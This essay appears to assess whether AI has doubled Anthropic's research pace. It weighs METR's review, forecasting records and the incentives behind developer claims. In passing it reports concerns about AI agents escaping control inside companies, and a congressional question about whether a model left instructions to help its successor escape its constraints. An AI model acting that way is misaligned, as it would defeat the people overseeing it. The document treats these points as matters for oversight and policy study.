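METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with what it had written privately. Anthropic's safety policy has included a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" since July 2026. According to Cotra, meeting it requires Anthropic to observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The doubling must also plausibly result from AI automating research, rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

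This threshold applies well before AI can do all the research. Anthropic regularly publishes a *Risk Report* on the dangers its models pose. In its review of the February 2026 edition, METR had criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. The next edition, *Risk Report* (August 2026), contains a section on the updated threshold.

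In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported this as early signs of acceleration. Anthropic did admit publicly that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before, as SiliconANGLE reports.

In the private version, which METR saw, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the same document, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

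The public wording was therefore defensible but misleading. A central estimate of slightly less than two does fall below the threshold, but the 1.5 per cent shortfall on that indicator is meaningless when METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Readers of the public version could not have known that Anthropic's estimate was so close to the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. But it disagrees about the threshold, which Anthropic intended as an early warning. METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed it.

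Anthropic's position had changed by November. In the week of METR's report, Cotra quoted Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statement came from Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files with the American regulator before it sells shares to the public. Cotra read METR's report to mean that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

That reading is reasonable but not certain, because METR and Anthropic's policy use different baselines. METR compares the current pace with Anthropic's average from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI made much difference. If Anthropic was unusually slow for part of METR's baseline period, its pace could have doubled by METR's measure and still be below the policy's threshold.

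### Can outsiders see the acceleration?

If Anthropic has doubled its research pace, some sign of it should appear in the models it releases. Ramez Naam, who thinks the feedback loop is much too weak to sustain itself, has not seen progress accelerate so far. Whether it has accelerated depends on the measure and the period.

Epoch AI tested four public measures of AI progress and found strong evidence that three have accelerated since 2023: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Scores for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, have risen two to three times as fast as scores for other models. But companies introduced reasoning models in 2024, when AI agents could do little to help with research. The acceleration is therefore evidence against steady progress, but it does not support the claim that AI caused the later change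 at Anthropic.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist finds the later change in data on publicly released models too. Anthropic's slope on the ordinary ECI roughly doubled in late 2025. OpenAI's slope had roughly doubled a year earlier. The two companies each sped up once, at different times, so the industry as a whole did not become four times as fast.

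nostalgebraist suggests that both changes may have the same cause. OpenAI began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning in 2024, and Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit later. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to help from AI agents, so a similar acceleration at Anthropic does not need that explanation either.

This is a stronger objection than the possibility of a single jump. After OpenAI changed its training method, its scores kept rising along the steeper line, so a new method can bring a lasting change of slope. Unreleased Anthropic models that also follow a steeper line fit nostalgebraist's explanation and METR's equally well.

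METR's account allows for part of this, since it attributes much of the change in late 2025 to causes other than AI. The disagreement is about what has kept the pace high since then. METR believes that AI became the main cause during 2026, but its reasons are redacted. A second acceleration at OpenAI would help settle the matter. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, so if agents are responsible, OpenAI's slope should rise again even though the company has already benefited from reasoning models.

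Other public signs are ambiguous. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that revenue from frontier AI seemed to be accelerating because of Anthropic, but expected Anthropic's growth to slow now that it had caught up with OpenAI. Todd also noted that the price of compute might be rising. Better algorithms would raise the price by making each chip more valuable, but so would a shortage of chips.

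Tests of research ability have given mixed results. On TasteVal, the leading models' efficiency at choosing experiments has improved much faster since December 2025, but the quality of their final solutions has not. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and judged the model's advance roughly on trend, though the tasks were too easy to reveal its limits. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), also writing for METR, warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that such abilities were also becoming harder to measure.

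### Benchmark tuning and the share sale

Some of the rise in AECI may come from tuning models to the benchmarks, which raises scores more than it makes the models useful for other work. A constant amount of tuning would have little effect on the ratio of the two slopes, because it would raise scores in both periods. Tuning would create a false acceleration only if Anthropic had tuned its models more and more closely to the benchmarks after October 2025.

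METR's suggestion that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' does not rule this out, since a company that tunes less than others can still tune more each year. The redacted estimates of algorithmic progress that METR saw may offer a better answer, because a measure such as the compute needed to reach a given error in pretraining would be much harder to inflate by practising for tests. If those estimates show progress speeding up as much as AECI does, tuning is an unlikely explanation. METR's overall judgement gives some reason to think that they do, but readers cannot check this because the estimates are redacted.

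Salvaggio raised a different kind of objection, pointing to Anthropic's plan to sell shares that month and to the redactions. A company seeking a very high valuation benefits from a report that its research is speeding up. Anthropic also benefits if the redactions hide evidence that might weaken a favourable conclusion.

Some facts count against the idea that METR found what Anthropic wanted. METR took no money, and its findings embarrassed the company by undermining the public wording of the August report. Mowshowitz notes that the size of the acceleration surprised people at METR. Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher whose formula Tadepalli used, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. People with low expectations are less likely to see a doubling because they were looking for one.

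These facts are better evidence that METR was honest than that its evidence was complete. Anthropic chose which requests to grant, and METR's staff could not try the unreleased models. Salvaggio's objection is therefore a good reason to treat the precise figures with caution. It is a weaker reason to think that no acceleration has happened, especially as a change in Anthropic's slope is visible in public data.

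### A faster pace or a self-sustaining loop?

Even an undisputed doubling of research speed would not be evidence of a self-sustaining loop. O'Shei describes the result as practical gains from better tools, not frictionless recursive self-improvement. People at Anthropic still direct the research, and the company has kept adding staff and chips, which a self-sustaining loop would not need.

To double overall progress, algorithms must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, if compute and staff keep growing at their usual rates, a loop of strength s speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1/(1 − s). The loop strength would therefore need to be about 0.6 to 0.67, well below the threshold of 1. It could be weaker still if some of the speed-up came from hiring or from faster growth in experimental compute.

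The same doubling could also be an early stage of a larger speed-up. With a constant strength of 0.6, algorithmic progress would climb to 2.5 times its old rate and stay there, while with a strength above 1 it would pass that rate and keep accelerating. We can't tell these cases apart from one estimate of the average pace over a year, particularly when the plausible range for overall progress runs from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate.

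Cotra thinks the second case deserves serious attention. If better models increasingly speed up researchers, the gains could compound very quickly, and the lack of an obvious bottleneck makes this harder to dismiss. Another year at this pace, with chips and staff growing no faster than before, would be evidence that the feedback was continuing, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Showing that the feedback was strong enough to sustain itself would require the pace to keep rising by more than the growth in chips and staff could explain.

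## What "soon" means and how forecasts have fared

The sceptics conclude that a self-sustaining loop is unlikely soon, but few say what "soon" means. Forecasters who give dates are mostly predicting other events, such as the arrival of AI that can replace AI researchers, which would not prove that the loop sustains itself.

### What the forecasts are about

Jack Clark sees a 60 per cent chance that AI will build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. He also makes claims that nobody could score, such as his statement in *Import AI 477* in October 2026 that it is evident "we're in the early stages of the singularity" (Clark, 2026).

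The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher". This is reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. The second milestone is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks.

METR (2025) asked about the pace of progress instead. In a pilot survey, it asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record in forecasting contests) whether some two-year period before 2029 would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. It measured progress in effective compute, which counts both bigger training runs and better algorithms. If algorithms provide between half and two thirds of progress and compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms would have to improve four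 to five times as fast as normal for two years to match that.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used the broadest milestone. Its panel forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

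| Milestone | Who answered, and when | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI builds its own successor | Clark, 2026 | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI beats top experts at virtually everything | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Progress three times as fast for two years | METR's pilot, August 2025 | Before 2029: experts 20%, superforecasters 8% |
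| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute's panel, April–May 2026 | Experts 2050, superforecasters 2047, if it comes before 2100 |

Forecasts depend heavily on the milestone chosen. The same panel also forecast a narrower one, and the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2030, 20 years before AGI. For superforecasters the gap was 19 years.

The choice of forecaster matters just as much. The panel's definition of AGI is similar to the AI Futures Project's second milestone, yet their dates are more than twenty years apart. The panel's 2050 date also assumes that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that only an 80 per cent chance. Combining the two medians gives a chance of roughly 40 per cent by 2050, so the panel's date is effectively later than 2050. The chance by 2039 is about 20 per cent, which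 is still substantial.

METR's pilot also treated automated research and faster progress as separate questions. The experts in the pilot thought the pace of progress would more likely than not triple if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical. The pilot had 18 participants, so these results are only suggestive.

### Why the AI Futures Project now expects 2027

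The AI Futures Project has changed its dates several times. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) gave Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, an earlier milestone, as 2027 or 2028, depending on the method. The 80 per cent interval for the 2027 estimate ran from 2025 to 2039. In December 2025, the group's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) made the median for full coding automation three to five years later, mostly because of improvements to the model, not new evidence. By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported little further change in August.

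METR's assessment of Anthropic was the main reason for the much larger change in November. Lifland and colleagues calculate that if the overall pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration, AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. They ran their model with many assumptions and kept only the runs that matched this figure. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027.

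That date depends heavily on the size of the speed-up, which is uncertain. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The runs that match it therefore have unusual assumptions, and they should not be the ones kept if the true speed-up is smaller. The date also moved later when Lifland and colleagues kept runs with a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

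Simpler methods gave later dates. Extrapolating the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extrapolating from staff-reported uplift gave mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on Anthropic's data, so they are not fully independent checks.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65 per cent of the pace in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. They later revised this figure to about 75 per cent. They also judged AI's contribution to research to be behind schedule. Nine months later, the 1.7-fold speed-up put that contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI became much more useful to researchers during 2026, or METR's estimate is too high.

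### Forecasts that were too slow

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, because what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

Todd's own forecasts were also too low. Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. AI reached 94 per cent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026.

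AI progress soon outpaced forecasts of how long a task AI can complete. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected METR's time horizon at 80 per cent success to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had predicted in January that the horizon at 50 per cent success would reach 24 hours by year's end. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though the interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to challenge the model.

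Ryan Greenblatt's forecast is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent in 2026. The actual figure may be 70 per cent. But METR would not have been surprised if overall progress were only 30 per cent faster. AI would then account for about 24 percentage points of the increase, which is within Greenblatt's range. The forecast was therefore probably too low, though METR's evidence does not rule it out.

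### Forecasts that were too fast

A year earlier, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalled fairly compelling arguments that AI progress would be very fast in 2025. If they had been right, AI might have been succeeding at eight-hour tasks half the time by August. Greenblatt instead found that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

*AI 2027* predicted a score of 85 per cent on the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5 per cent. Forecasters in a separate survey expected 88 per cent by the end of 2025, and the result was 81 per cent. Naam finds a much larger gap in the length of research tasks AI can do at 80 per cent success, where *AI 2027*'s figures are 111 times OpenAI's internal measurement and 114 times Google's.

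The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous tracker of prominent predictions, has settled five so far and counts four as misses. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90 per cent of code that year. Amodei's prediction was too early but not absurd, at least at Anthropic, where Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of merged code by May 2026. Five prominent predictions are too few to show how accurate company leaders are in general.

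Older records do not show a consistent bias towards underestimating AI. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites an analysis of 64 forecasting questions about AI settled by July 2021. The analysis found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Machine-learning researchers who answered a 2016 survey overestimated progress in games and robotics and underestimated it in language.

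The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reviews forecasts that 169 people made in 2022. On the 38 questions that had settled by mid-2025, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall. Those questions covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, so the result does not contradict Todd's finding that experts did better on AI. Citing the Institute's separate review of AI forecasts, Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress and that he could well be the next to do so.

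### Institutions and the pace of effects

Forecasters have predicted AI's wider economic effects better than its abilities. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that people and organisations will continue to limit the pace of such effects more than AI's abilities will.

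They develop a position that two of them set out in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which compared AI to electricity and the internet. They consider AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. In medicine, AI may discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They ask whether regulators could speed up this testing, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations.

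Kapoor and colleagues also take recursive self-improvement seriously, and plan regular tests of whether AI can do open-ended research. Their argument is mainly about what happens after AI automates research, so it does not imply that automation is far away. An AI company can run an experiment on its own chips without waiting for a regulator or persuading customers to change how they work. Institutions would slow recursive self-improvement only where it depends on them, for example if governments restricted automated research or delayed new power stations.

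Revenue is some evidence against very slow adoption. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion by July. But customers can buy a lot of AI before it changes output or employment much, so this does not refute Kapoor and colleagues.

In METR's pilot, experts and superforecasters disagreed in the same way about effects. The questions covered extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, or global energy use doubling within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18 per cent for every event and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent. Both groups gave higher probabilities when told to assume that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast, but the gap remained. The superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent such extremes.

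### What past underestimates justify

The recent run of underestimates is partly due to when people check forecasts. If someone predicts that AI will reach a milestone in 2054, a success in 2026 would prove the date too late, but nobody can prove it too early until 2054 has passed. Reviews of forecasts whose dates haven't passed will therefore find more underestimates than overestimates. Forecasts for a fixed date that has passed give a fairer picture. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

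Many of the misses also share a cause. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so many of his forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. These misses are therefore closer to one error than to several independent ones. Todd had corrected it by the end of 2025, and later forecasts were more accurate. Anyone who now makes a forecast earlier because past ones were too slow may be correcting the same error twice, especially if the forecast already assumes the faster trend, as the AI Futures Project's does.

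Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who predicted AI's abilities well by extending trends have done worse at predicting politics and culture, which increasingly shape what happens with AI. A good forecasting record may not carry over to automated research either, since most of the successful forecasts were about tests with clear scores.

The record justifies giving less weight to distant dates. AI researchers were wrong by almost three decades about mathematics, so a median forecast of 2050 for AGI is weak evidence that automated research is not close. Correcting for past overoptimism would also change the AI Futures Project's date by only a few years. If the group expects a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, progress at 75 per cent of the expected pace would move the date to mid-2028. A wait three times as long as expected, the worst case in Todd's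 rule for company leaders, would move it to 2030.

These adjustments assume that the forecast is wrong only about speed. If AI cannot learn to choose good research questions without much more real-world data, the delay could be far longer. Nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of self-sustaining acceleration, so we cannot tell from the record whether research would keep speeding up once AI had automated it.

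## How much weight a developer's claims deserve

The sceptics' fifth premise is that developers' claims about their own research are self-interested and that outsiders cannot check them. Much of this is true, but the claims may still be worth something. Jurors learn from self-interested witnesses by considering what a witness stands to gain and how easily someone could expose a lie. AI companies are harder to judge this way because they gain from exaggerating to some audiences and from playing things down to others.

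### Reasons to exaggerate and to play down

A company's most obvious reason to exaggerate is to raise money from investors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the company's share-sale document that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. The company had $131 billion on hand and had committed to spend roughly $800 billion on compute, so it must earn or raise much more. Investors are more likely to provide the money if they believe AI is speeding up the company's research.

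Companies also compete for researchers, who like to work where progress is fastest. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, expect companies whose models do well on tests of research ability to publish the results for marketing and recruiting. Companies with weak results may not publish them.

Some critics think that developers can profit even from alarming claims. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argues that the company cannot afford to lose its place in an oligopoly unless its revenue keeps accelerating. Warnings about self-improving AI could help Anthropic if they led to rules that its smaller rivals struggled to meet. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that heavy spending, rather than safety, could be the real reason for a slowdown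 at Anthropic and OpenAI. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, which fits that explanation poorly, though the $800 billion of commitments still leaves room for suspicion.

A developer might play down a speed-up mainly because of regulation, public alarm and its own promises. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that an investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, could bring significant costs and force changes to its models. Chan and colleagues point out that evidence of AI outperforming people at research could raise fears of unemployment or an uncontrollable intelligence explosion. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that, under its safety policy, it would have to make its *Risk Reports*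 more comprehensive if it became less confident that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research.

A listener therefore has to ask of each claim separately whom it would please and what the company risks by making it.

| Anthropic's claim | Who would welcome it | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude writes over 80 per cent of merged code | Investors, customers, recruits | Little, since outsiders cannot count the code |
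| The eightfold rise in code overstates the gain in productivity | Readers wary of hype | Some enthusiasm among investors |
| AI has not yet doubled the pace of research (August) | Regulators, and staff who would have extra duties under the safety policy | Embarrassment, if someone sees the private estimate |
| METR is broadly right that the pace has doubled (December) | Investors | Tighter regulation and pressure to slow down |

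In August Anthropic had a motive to give a low estimate, and METR later found that its public wording was more reassuring than its private wording. In this case, the clearest known one of misleading wording about research speed, Anthropic made the speed-up look smaller, whereas sceptics usually worry about exaggeration.

A claim is more convincing if it would be expensive to make falsely. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the share-sale document warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section on risks at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. The company risks little by including such warnings, even though they look like admissions against interest. Investors can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the filing, even if nobody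 meant to deceive them, so lawyers advise companies to list every danger they can think of. The same law makes a false figure for spending or revenue very expensive, so the document's accounts are much better evidence than its warnings and forecasts.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's filing plays down the dangers, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most AI alignment problems as ordinary engineering. Mills considers the warnings among the most extreme in the history of share sales. Both can be right, since the warnings are dire compared with those of other companies but mild compared with the essays of Anthropic's own leaders.

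Amodei's decision to delay a training run by at least six weeks is better evidence of sincere concern than another essay would have been, because delaying a run can hurt a company more than publishing an essay. But a company worried about security might delay a run whether its research had sped up by 30 per cent or by 200, so the decision is weak evidence about research speed.

### When a claim counts as evidence

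A claim is evidence for something only if the speaker would be likelier to make it when it is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures how much likelier:

likelihood ratio = probability of the claim if true / probability of the claim if false

A listener updates a belief by multiplying its odds by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the claim provides no evidence, however confident the developer sounds. A ratio below 1 lowers the odds.

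Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI has doubled a company's pace of progress, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The company then announces a doubling. The reader guesses that the company would announce this 90 per cent of the time if it were true, but also 60 per cent of the time if it were false, because investors like to hear it. The announcement is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the doubling is real, so the odds rise to 0.375 and the probability to 27 per cent.

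An outside evaluator then reports that the pace has doubled. How much this report should change the reader's view depends on how often such an evaluator would report a doubling that had not happened. The last two rows of the table are alternatives that each follow the company's statement. All the inputs are invented.

| Evidence | Chance if the pace has doubled | Chance if it has not | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
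|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's statement | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| Outside report using independent data | 70% | 15% | 4.7 | 64% |
| Outside report using the company's data | 70% | 28% | 2.5 | 48% |

The third row has a lower ratio because even an honest, competent evaluator can inherit errors from the company's data, such as scores that rose because the company tuned its models more and more closely to the benchmarks.

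METR's November report on Anthropic is closer to the third row than to the second, since METR could not test the unreleased models itself. Salvaggio says METR has close ties to the industry it monitors, which could lower the ratio a little further, although METR has been willing to contradict Anthropic in public, and that counts against a strong bias. The ratio also depends on the exact hypothesis. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up of only 1.3 times, so its report is much better evidence that progress has accelerated than that its pace has doubled.

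The result also depends on the reader's initial estimate. A reader who began at 5 per cent would end at 27 per cent with the independent report and at 16 per cent with the dependent one. Two people can therefore agree about how reliable the same evidence is and still disagree about whether the pace has doubled.

Ten similar announcements from a company are hardly stronger evidence than one, because a company that had a reason to exaggerate the first time has the same reason the next nine times. If the reader treated them as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the probability would rise from 20 to over 93 per cent.

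Reassuring claims can be weighed in the same way. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI has doubled a company's pace, and the company then says it has not. If the company would say this 80 per cent of the time when it was true and 30 per cent of the time when it was false, the reader's estimate should fall to 9 per cent. If a safety policy made the company so reluctant to admit a doubling that it would deny one 60 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall only to 16 per cent.

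### What a company's silence means

Companies can also mislead by publishing only the true facts that suit them. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman (*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*) and Paul Milgrom (*Good News and Bad News*) each explained why this should be hard to get away with. In their models, a seller knows how good a product is and can prove it at no cost. The seller may stay silent but cannot lie, and buyers know that the seller has the facts.

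Suppose quality runs from 1 to 10, with every level equally common. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would expect the average, 5.5. Sellers with a quality of 6 or more would then do better by proving it. Once they have, buyers know that a silent seller has at most a 5, and expect a 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 now prove their quality too, so the average among the silent falls to 2, and sellers with a 3 gain by doing the same. This continues until only the worst sellers stay silent. Buyers can therefore treat silence about a checkable fact as bad news.

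Trade secrecy weakens this inference because it gives sellers with good news a reason to stay silent too. In the same example, suppose half the sellers at every level must keep quiet to protect a secret. Among the rest, only those with a quality of 5 or more prove it. The average quality of all the silent sellers is then about 4.6, only slightly below the overall average. The economist Robert Verrecchia reached a similar conclusion in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), which shows that if disclosure has a cost, buyers cannot tell whether a silent company has bad news or news not good enough to justify the cost.

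What counts as bad news for an AI company also depends on the audience. Investors would be disappointed if research had barely sped up, while regulators would be alarmed if it had tripled in speed. If the company leaves out the figure, an outsider could suspect either result.

METR read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's November report and published its overall conclusion. Unless METR misread that evidence, it cannot all point to a negligible speed-up. Redactions this extensive are not inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from a few exceptions that it notes. That report concerned the danger of AI agents escaping control inside the companies. Information about this danger is probably less useful to a competitor than information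 about how to do research faster, so the difference in redactions somewhat supports Anthropic's explanation.

A British parliamentary committee is now testing that explanation. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to give the House of Commons business committee the unredacted report. White said the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, but accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026), who chairs the committee, asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December.

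Confidential disclosure would remove most of the commercial objection, since competitors would not see the report. If Anthropic refuses even then, Grossman's and Milgrom's argument applies more strongly, but still not fully, because even an honest company could fear that politicians or their staff would leak the text.

Selective disclosure is harder to notice when a company publishes a lot. Suppose a company tracks 20 measures of research speed, and each has a 10 per cent chance of doubling by luck in a year with no real speed-up. The chance that at least one doubles is 88 per cent. If the company announces whichever measure has doubled, it gives outsiders almost no evidence of a speed-up, because it would nearly always have something to announce. If it had named one measure in advance, a doubling would be up to ten times as likely with a real speed-up as without one. OpenAI and Anthropic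 have added new measures to their reports as their research has changed. There may be good reasons for this, but measures a company commits to before seeing the results deserve more trust.

### How hard the evidence is to fake

Evidence about a company's research ranges from statements anyone could make to documents the company must hand over by law. The table lists these kinds of evidence from easiest to hardest to fake.

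| Kind of evidence | How a company could still mislead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Exaggerate, or choose reassuring words | "Not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Published metric | Pick flattering measures or change definitions | Claude's share of merged code |
| Data shared with an evaluator | Leave out inconvenient records | The extra documents METR saw for its May 2026 review |
| Outside access to staff and records | Turn down requests, or redact the findings | METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic |
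| Legal compulsion | Break the law, or delay in court | The FTC's demands for documents and testimony |

METR's May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows how much changes when an outsider sees the data behind a statement. In its February argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk, Anthropic wrote that no participant in its staff survey believed the model met the relevant threshold. That threshold was roughly whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. METR examined the survey questions and answers behind Anthropic's statement.

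The lowest probability that participants could choose was "<50%", so an employee who put the chance at 2 per cent and one who put it at 40 per cent would have ticked the same box. Even a unanimous result therefore could not show that the risk was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as less than 1 per cent, or letting people write any number.

Five of the 16 participants had at first chosen something higher. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, though one of them never answered the question directly. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to suspect strong pressure. But Anthropic did not question the other 11, so it could correct only mistakes that made the model look too capable. Employees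 could also see from the survey's title and opening line that the company would use it to decide whether the model had reached a high level of risk, which may have influenced their answers.

METR concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support the company's case, and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a whole field of research. Public use can provide this check only for released models, so the check is missing when an acceleration depends on models that only employees can use.

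Anthropic had the power to veto the May review. If a company can block reviews, the public may see only the ones it can tolerate, so praise in a published review is weaker evidence than it would be if the company had no veto, while criticism is at least as strong. Anthropic did let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been easy to notice, and outsiders could have treated the missing review as bad news.

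A company can't choose what to hand over when the law compels it to disclose information. According to Curi, the FTC's demands to Anthropic and OpenAI run to 50 pages each and cover security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The agency has also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Its inquiry concerns harm to consumers, not the speed of research, but it shows that an American agency can obtain internal documents from these companies.

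In August 2026, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including one about whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*). They also wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but only the Republican Speaker could arrange that. According to Representative Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic each sent some information about their security incidents, but less than the members had requested.

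Even evidence that is difficult to fake can take expertise to interpret. A committee with thousands of pages of compelled documents might learn less than METR did from fifteen interviews with researchers, because METR's staff knew what to ask. Compelling developers to disclose documents would therefore work best if expert evaluators were also involved.

### What employees believe and when they speak

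Employees know more than outsiders about unreleased models, so their beliefs might be a useful guide. *The AI expectations gap*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, reports surveys in which 91 per cent of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults.

Much of that gap could come from who works at Anthropic. People who expect AI to transform science are more likely to apply for a job there, to stay, and perhaps to answer a survey about it. Suppose 39 per cent of possible recruits held the belief, and believers were 16 times as likely as others to end up among the respondents. The survey would then find 91 per cent even if Anthropic's staff knew nothing that outsiders didn't. If 60 per cent of people with the right skills held the belief, which seems more realistic, believers would need to be only about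 seven times as likely to end up among the respondents. Many employees also own shares in the company, so they may find it easier to believe in a future that would make them rich.

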